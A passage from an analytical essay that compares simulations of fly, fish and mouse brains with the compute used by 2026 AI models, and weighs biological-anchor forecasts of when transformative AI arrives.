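Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the simulation, and eight could activate the motor neuron. The model was less good at predicting the effects of silencing neurons. Silencing any one of five of these types makes flies extend the proboscis less, but the model predicted a substantial effect for only three.

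In a stricter test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not, 4 did. Its accuracy was therefore 95%, compared with 87% for always predicting "no movement". Its positive predictions were more impressive, because 91% of those types lifted the proboscis, compared with 13% of all the types tested. The wiring clearly mattered, because when the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 before.

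The team also investigated some of the model's failures. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. The team suspected that it acts through neuropeptides, which the model lacks. When they disabled a gene that the cell needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Another cell type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor, which can't have any effect in a model whose neurons never fire without input. Neither explanation requires more detailed dendrites or synapses.

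Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so the neurons in the fly model need about 5e8 to 5e9 FLOP/s in total. If each needed a seven-layer network like the one that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a rat cell, the total would be 2.5e15 FLOP/s. The fly's neurons are much smaller than a rat's pyramidal cells, so this comparison can't rule out that mammalian neurons need the larger amount of computation per cell. The tests of the fly model were also fairly coarse, since they mostly measured whether a cell fires and not when, and the simulated fly can't learn.

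Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested finer predictions in a smaller region. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Nearly every neuron is a single compartment whose voltage leaks away over time. The map supplied the number of synapses in each connection. The team found the remaining 734 unknown settings without using recordings of neural activity, by training the network on film clips until it could detect how each part of the picture was moving.

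Researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with published experiments. The median prediction of those ten was correct for all 32 cell types on whether each prefers light or dark, and the single best version got 30 right. The network also identified the fly's two known families of motion-detecting cells.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed detail and, for a fair test, trained the simpler networks from scratch. Networks with only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. In a separate comparison, they kept the full wiring but chose the other settings at random. This network still predicted well whether a cell prefers light or dark, but not which direction of motion it responds to. For this task, the detailed wiring and suitable settings both mattered, while one compartment was enough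 for almost every cell.

The exception is a neuron called CT1, which spans the whole optic lobe. Earlier work had found that its parts act almost independently, so counting it as one neuron would miss most of what it does. The team therefore gave it a separate compartment for each of the 721 columns in each of two regions, or 1,442 in total.

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another in a living fly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) proposes measuring these effects by stimulating neurons and recording the response. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs are directly connected, so the map could reduce the number of effects to measure by a factor of 10,000.

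Simulated fly bodies have improved faster than simulated brains. One by Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) has 67 segments and can walk, fly and turn sharply. But the artificial network that controls it learned to do so by trial and error and by imitating real flies, so the body's lifelike movement provides no evidence about which parts of a fly's brain to count. A second simulated body, NeuroMechFly, has used Lappalainen's visual network to follow another fly. This comes closer to testing which parts to count.

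### Fish, mice and human-sized networks

Even simpler units can be enough to model a narrow function. After a zebrafish moves its eyes, neurons in its brainstem keep firing to hold the eyes in place. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 of these neurons and 75,000 synapses from one young fish, using only firing rates and weighted sums. The model correctly predicted how strongly neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

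The MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of about 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse watched films. By January 2025, the team had checked and corrected only about 1,700 axons, so the map is not yet a wiring diagram that someone could simulate.

Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a "foundation model", a large network meant for reuse on new data, on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice. To apply it to a new mouse, they kept the network's core and retrained only the parts that connect it to that animal. The model predicted how neurons would respond to new films. Its internal units don't correspond to neurons or synapses, so its success suggests that a machine can reproduce much of the visual cortex's response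 to images without copying those units. However, like the image classifiers that Carlsmith used, the model covers only part of what this tissue does.

Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, came closest to testing the effect of removing detail from a simulation of a mammal's brain. In 2020, they built two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same connections. The first gave detailed dendrites to the 52,000 neurons at its centre, and the second reduced every neuron to a point. After tuning, the two versions matched recorded firing rates about equally well. A later study found that the detailed version produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the cortex's layers, but the researchers fixed this by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas, without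 adding finer detail to the neurons.

This is good evidence that dendritic detail makes little difference to average firing rates. It is much weaker evidence about thinking or learning, because neither version of the simulation could do any task that a mouse does.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated a network as large as a human brain, with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. After they fitted it to brain scans of people looking at pictures, its activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. Scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so very different networks could fit them equally well, and the match doesn't show that this level of detail is enough to reproduce the brain's computation.

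Memory was a tight constraint because the processors had 16 gigabytes each, which together came to less than five bytes per synapse. An earlier simulation of 68 billion neurons in the human cerebellum used all of Japan's K computer, at about 1.1e16 FLOP/s, and ran 578 times slower than real time. Matching real time on the same kind of machine would take about 6.5e18 FLOP/s, or 1e8 FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating a simple neuron takes far less arithmetic than this, and much of the machine's capacity was probably idle while it waited for data.

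Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the arithmetic directly. They put a mouse neuron at 0.3 million FLOP/s if it is a point and 4 million if it has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. If human neurons cost the same, 86 billion of them would need

8.6e10 × 0.3 to 4 million = 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s

Giving every neuron five compartments therefore adds only about one order of magnitude. How often the program updates the synapses matters more. The MICrONS map averages about 4,400 synapses per neuron. Updating each one every tenth of a millisecond would take at least 4.4e7 FLOP/s per neuron, over ten times the higher figure for the neuron itself. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. Neither of their models includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term learning.

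### Experiments that could settle more

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single cortical neuron to read handwritten digits, which would test the processing inside a cell without a map of the brain. An experimenter could assign the pixels of an image to different synapses, stimulate those synapses with light, and reward the cell for firing at a "3" and not at other digits. The 2026 version used a simulated cell, so it did not show whether a living neuron could learn the task by itself.

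The digit-reading result is easy to misinterpret because the task is easy. A single layer of weighted sums already classifies about nine in ten of the standard test digits correctly, so a neuron would have to do clearly better than that before anyone could credit its dendrites with its accuracy.

Even a complete success would not justify the 2e10 FLOP/s of the seven-layer network. An artificial network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has roughly 79,000 weights and classifies about 97% of the digits correctly. At two FLOP per weight and ten images per second, it needs only 1.6e6 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain did that much computation, the total would be 1.6e17 FLOP/s, just above Carlsmith's mechanistic range. A failure would also be inconclusive, because the experimenter might simply have given the cell the wrong teaching signal.

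Other experiments would bear on other units:

| Experiment | Result | Unit it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Train one living neuron on digits | Much better than a weighted sum | Processing in dendrites |
| Train one living neuron on digits | No better than a weighted sum | Synaptic events, weakly |
| Simulate a whole fly with point neurons | Normal behaviour in new situations | Synaptic events and firing decisions |
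| Simulate a whole fly, refitting each version | Works only with dendritic compartments | Segments of neurons |
| Simulate a trained fly | Keeps its memories only if the model includes the chemistry inside cells | Molecular processes |
| Replace groups of neurons with a few variables | Can still learn new tasks | Groups of neurons |

The whole-animal experiments need much better data. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure how each one responds to its inputs. The ZAPBench benchmark scores models on predicting 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of one young zebrafish, and researchers are mapping the same fish's connections. With both the recordings and the map, modellers could compare different units on one brain. But the recordings have only about one image per second, so they can't show whether the timing of individual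 spikes matters.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of a longer report, says the main barrier to brain emulation is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within a decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Forecasters who expect transformative AI before then will have to rely on emulations of smaller animals, whose neurons may each do less computation than a human pyramidal cell.

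## Evidence from the compute that AI systems use

AI systems already do many human tasks without copying any part of a brain, so forecasters don't need to emulate one to find out how much compute those tasks take. Drexler had to use systems that each did one job, but a single language model can now write software, translate and answer exam questions.

### Compute per second

Most leading AI companies keep the size of their models secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, so anyone can count them. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, that model has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The active number is so much smaller because the model is a "mixture of experts", which contains many subnetworks and sends each token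 through only a few of them. At two FLOP per active parameter, that gives

2 FLOP × 1.6e10 active parameters = 3.2e10 FLOP per token

The model generates about 230 tokens per second, so its run-time compute is

3.2e10 FLOP per token × 230 tokens per second = 7e12 FLOP/s

This is about three-quarters of the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range (1e13 FLOP/s), 1/140 of his central estimate (1e15), and 1/14,000 of the top of the range (1e17).

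The calculation leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on two earlier models, indicates how large this work can be. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters alone take 1e11 FLOP per token, so V3.2 must have needed at least 3.6e11, about five times what the rule of two FLOP per parameter gives for its 37 billion. DeepSeek designed its newer models to reduce this work, but 7e12 could still be a few times too low for long tasks.

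The speed matters more, and it depends on the hardware. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports a test in which one session had a rack of 72 processors to itself. At 848 tokens per second, the model performs 2.7e13 FLOP/s. At the speed of human speech, about 3.3 tokens per second, it would perform 1e11 FLOP/s. The same model giving the same answer can therefore exceed the low end of Carlsmith's range or fall a hundred times short of it.

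The best closed models are probably larger. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per second, such a model would perform 9e13 FLOP/s, still less than a tenth of 1e15.

### Compute per finished task

A comparison of rates ignores how long the machine and the person take. To compare the total compute that each uses on a task, we have to include both times:

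ratio per task = ratio per second × (machine's time ÷ person's time)

Artificial Analysis ran V4.1 Flash through ten sets of tests, including office work, programming and exam questions, at an average cost of $0.26 per task. If all of that money paid for output, at $1.20 per million tokens, the model generated about 217,000 tokens and used 7e15 FLOP per task. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would use the same amount in seven seconds. Fresh input costs a quarter as much per token and takes about the same arithmetic, so the model could have used up to four times as much compute.

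Billing records can also make an agent's compute look larger than it is. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Franzen (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that an agent may reread far more text than it reads for the first time. The server stores its earlier work on the reread text, so it doesn't repeat most of the arithmetic.

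The model can use more compute on longer tasks. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best closed models handle tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same level about four months later. The table shows how many tokens V4.1 Flash would have to generate to use as much compute as a brain uses in eight hours.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain compute in eight hours (FLOP) | Equivalent output (tokens) | Price of the output |
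|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 3e17 | 9 million | $11 |
| 1e15 | 3e19 | 900 million | $1,100 |
| 1e17 | 3e21 | 90 billion | $110,000 |

The model generated 210 million tokens across all of Artificial Analysis' tests, which took about 7e18 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would use that much compute in under two hours, and nobody could finish the tests in that time. But the model also failed many of them. Its score of 45 on the overall index was well short of full marks, though far above the median of 19 for comparable models.

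Suppose the model uses 200,000 tokens to finish a job that takes a person eight hours. It takes about 15 minutes and uses 1/4,500 of the compute that a brain at 1e15 would use in eight hours. If it needs ten million tokens of reasoning, it takes 12 hours and uses 1/90. The ratio per second is 1/140 in both cases, so the model's advantage per task is much larger than its advantage per second when it works quickly, and slightly smaller when it reasons for a long time.

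Teams of agents raise the total further. About 140 copies of V4.1 Flash working at once would use 1e15 FLOP/s. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the startup's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The compute used isn't public, but for illustration, 1,000 copies of V4.1 Flash running for three days would use 2e21 FLOP. A brain would use that much in six years at 1e13 FLOP/s, in three weeks at 1e15 and in five hours at 1e17.

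The total should also include failed attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it solved or made progress on 372. If every attempt took the same compute, each result took about 11 times the compute of one attempt. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on ideas that fail, and a fair comparison would count that time too.

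### Training compute and a human lifetime

People and models both have to learn before they can work. Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime is 1e24 FLOP, which is a billion seconds at 1e15 FLOP/s. Jared Kaplan, one of the physicists Carlsmith consulted, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That is less than 100 lifetimes at Cotra's figure.

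For DeepSeek's models, we can estimate the amount directly. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, two to run the network forwards and four for the backward pass. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.9e10 parameters × 3.3e13 tokens = 1e25 FLOP

The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5e24 FLOP of training compute. These totals leave out the later stages of training. The table divides each model's training compute by a human lifetime of brain activity.

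| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime (FLOP) | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | A model at 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 1 |

Training these models took less computation than one person's brain uses in 32 years if the brain's rate is at the top of Carlsmith's range, but hundreds or thousands of times more if it is at the bottom.

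A developer can also spread training over many more tasks than a person can. If V4-Flash did a billion tasks, its training would come to 2.5e15 FLOP per task. At Cotra's figure, the learning of a person who works 10,000 days comes to 1e20 FLOP per day worked, over three times what the brain uses during the working day itself.

Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably took more than 1e26, and guesses 3e26 for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. We therefore can't assume that the company's most capable model stayed under the limit. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

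Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a forecaster has to convert Kaplan's figure before comparing it with them. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP in 2020. This is above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's 1e31. If algorithms have become six times as efficient each year, the equivalent is 5e30, about half the short-horizon anchor.

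### What success and failure establish

If an AI system completes a task, the compute it used is enough for that task, given its software and memory. The minimum could be much lower, and other tasks could need much more. Carlsmith's definition of matching the brain covers every cognitive task a person can do, so a list of successes can show that an amount of compute is enough to match the brain only if the list includes the hardest tasks.

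AI's success in research mathematics is important because many people expected this to be among the hardest tasks to automate. It shows that producing original proofs doesn't require molecular detail or anything else found only in brains. We can't yet estimate well how much compute the proofs took, because the companies that produced them haven't published the size of their models or the length of the runs. V4.1 Flash has a published size, but it didn't prove these theorems.

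Ordinary paid work remains harder for AI in some respects. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%.

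We can't tell from the score alone whether the failed projects need more FLOP/s than Fable 5.2 uses. The model may have failed because it had too little compute, but it may also not have been trained on such projects, handle the necessary software badly, or lose track of a client's instructions. A better algorithm might finish the same projects with less compute.

The amount of compute used in training often doesn't fully explain a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scored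 137, compared with 149 for o3. Better pretraining therefore can't explain these gains.

Part of the improvement may still come from run-time compute, because o3 reasons at length before answering and Sonnet 3.7 can too. A developer can test this by letting a failing model reason ten times longer. If it then succeeds, a shortage of run-time compute was at least part of the problem. The compute requirement remains unknown if the model still fails, because a larger network might succeed.

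### The gap in data

The comparison with a lifetime looks very different if we count words instead of FLOP. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens amount to about 25 trillion words. A person who listened to speech nonstop for a billion seconds, at 2.5 words per second, would hear 2.5 billion words, about one ten-thousandth as many.

| | A person at 1e15 FLOP/s | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in learning (FLOP) | 1e24 | 1e25 | 10 |
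| Words | 2.5e9 | 2.5e13 | 10,000 |
| FLOP per word | 4e14 | 4e11 | 1/1,000 |

The model used ten times as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, and 10,000 times as many words as a person would hear in a lifetime of nonstop listening. Nobody listens nonstop, so the real gap in words is wider. A different brain estimate would change the first and last rows but not the second. Even at 1e13 FLOP/s, the brain would perform ten times as much computation per word as the model.

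People also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which a count of words leaves out. The model's 25 trillion words of training text take up about 1e15 bits when stored as plain text. The cones of one eye can transmit 1.6e9 bits per second, or 1.6e18 bits over a billion seconds, which is over a thousand times as much data as the model receives. But people who have been blind from birth learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so most of those bits can't be necessary for such skills. As with FLOP, the size of the gap between person and model depends on which quantity we count.

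Evolution also gives people a head start. The genome holds at most 6e9 bits, according to Zheng and Meister, so it couldn't store nearly as much information as the model's training text. But it could specify a good learning procedure, which would let a child learn more from each example.

The data gap is good evidence that FLOP alone is the wrong measure of what it takes to produce intelligence. Two learners can use similar amounts of computation and need very different amounts of experience. This matters most for skills with few examples to learn from. Developers have trillions of words of text and can check mathematical proofs automatically, but they have far fewer records of freelance projects from the first instruction to the client's verdict. A forecaster who estimates only FLOP will therefore tend to predict too early a date for AI to learn skills like completing freelance projects,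 unless researchers learn to substitute compute for data. Reinforcement learning does this to some extent, since the model generates its own attempts, but someone still has to provide tasks and a way to score them.

### Whether a brain quantity can date AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2021 essay that we can't predict when advanced AI will arrive from any estimate of the brain's compute. He said nobody would predict that AI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, as a brain does, because computers and brains use power so differently. He thought the same was true of computation. The number of FLOP an AI system needs depends on its algorithms, and we can't learn which algorithms people will find, or when, by comparing the compute of a brain with that of a machine built on other principles.

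Moravec's forecast shows how hard it is to judge such a method. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's speed at 1e13 operations per second and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach it before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Yudkowsky treated the 2010 date as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Others replied that Moravec regarded hardware as a prerequisite and expected human equivalence in about 40 years, around 2028. That date looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2021. V4.1 Flash runs at close to 1e13 FLOP/s, although that figure depends partly on the speed at which it happens to run, and its 552 billion weights would not fit in the memory of a $1,000 computer.

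The record supports Yudkowsky on the main point. The thousandfold difference in FLOP per word shows that brains and language models use computation very differently, and Cotra's central date looks too late even though her figure for the brain hasn't changed. Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to upset the calculation, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such shift by 2026. The nearest candidate is long reasoning at run time, which noticeably improved AI systems from 2024 but didn't replace the underlying networks. Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on a paradigm shift, that either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or people would look for better ones, and that AI would arrive before 2050 in both cases. Existing methods do seem to be working sooner than she thought.

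The ratio is still somewhat informative. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, most Claude models of 2026 took less than 100 lifetimes of brain computation to train, while a large training run can use about 8,000 lifetimes of the brain's energy. On that estimate, FLOP was a closer guide than energy. If the brain performs 1e13 FLOP/s, FLOP did no better. The near match is also weaker evidence because Cotra's anchors cover 13 orders of magnitude, so one of them was likely to land near the truth.

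Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes many of the criticisms and defends a more modest use of the method. He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which try to include every major factor that affects temperature. Her model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't treat its median as the most likely year. He also doubts that developers will produce transformative AI in one giant training run. He expects narrow systems to become gradually broader as they attract money and generate data.

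His argument is that by some date developers will be able to afford even very wasteful training. If that date passes without transformative AI, the delay calls for an explanation. From this he drew three probabilities:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

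A forecaster who uses the anchors to find a date by which compute should be plentiful needs a brain estimate that is very unlikely to be too low, so 1e17 or even 1e21 is more relevant than 1e15. At the slower growth rate of 3.6-fold per year, developers reach the long-horizon anchor in 2053 if the brain estimate is 1e17 and in 2066 if it is 1e21. Karnofsky's date of 2060 is therefore late enough for the first estimate but not for the second. The bound also depends on researchers finding a way to use the compute. If existing methods stop improving with scale, or if some skills can't be learned by trial and error, a huge amount of compute won't help.

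None of the dates in Karnofsky's forecasts has passed, so they can't yet be shown to be wrong. His claim that transformative AI probably won't take until 2100 has become easier to defend. His upper limit for 2036 now looks too low, since forecasters who expect transformative AI in the late 2020s would put the probability well above 50%. Karnofsky had warned that profitable AI could attract investment, which would speed up progress in algorithms and attract still more investment. For this reason, he thought Cotra's model probably understated the chance of transformative AI by 2036.

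Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a case for the lifetime anchor in 2021. If researchers work out how the human brain learns and build a machine that learns the same way, he argued, it should need about as much experience as a person, because data efficiency comes from the learning algorithm. Training it would take close to 1e24 FLOP, without the thousandfold increase that Cotra added for AI's slower learning. Cotra discounted low values because some company would already have succeeded if they were right. That argument would also be much weaker, because a company with enough compute still can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

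The leading systems of 2026 don't test this argument, because they learn from trillions of tokens, unlike a child. Kaplan's figure puts actual training runs surprisingly near the lifetime anchor, but those runs used far more data and far less computation per word. Byrnes's scenario still deserves some weight. If it is right, developers have had enough compute for several years, since even V4-Flash used more than 1e24 FLOP. The arrival date then depends on when someone finds the algorithm, which nobody can predict from a measurement of the brain's FLOP/s. Raising the brain estimate to 1e17 FLOP/s would change little, because developers can also reach 1e26 FLOP. Only an estimate such as 1e21 FLOP/s, which puts a lifetime at 1e30 FLOP, would make compute the obstacle again.
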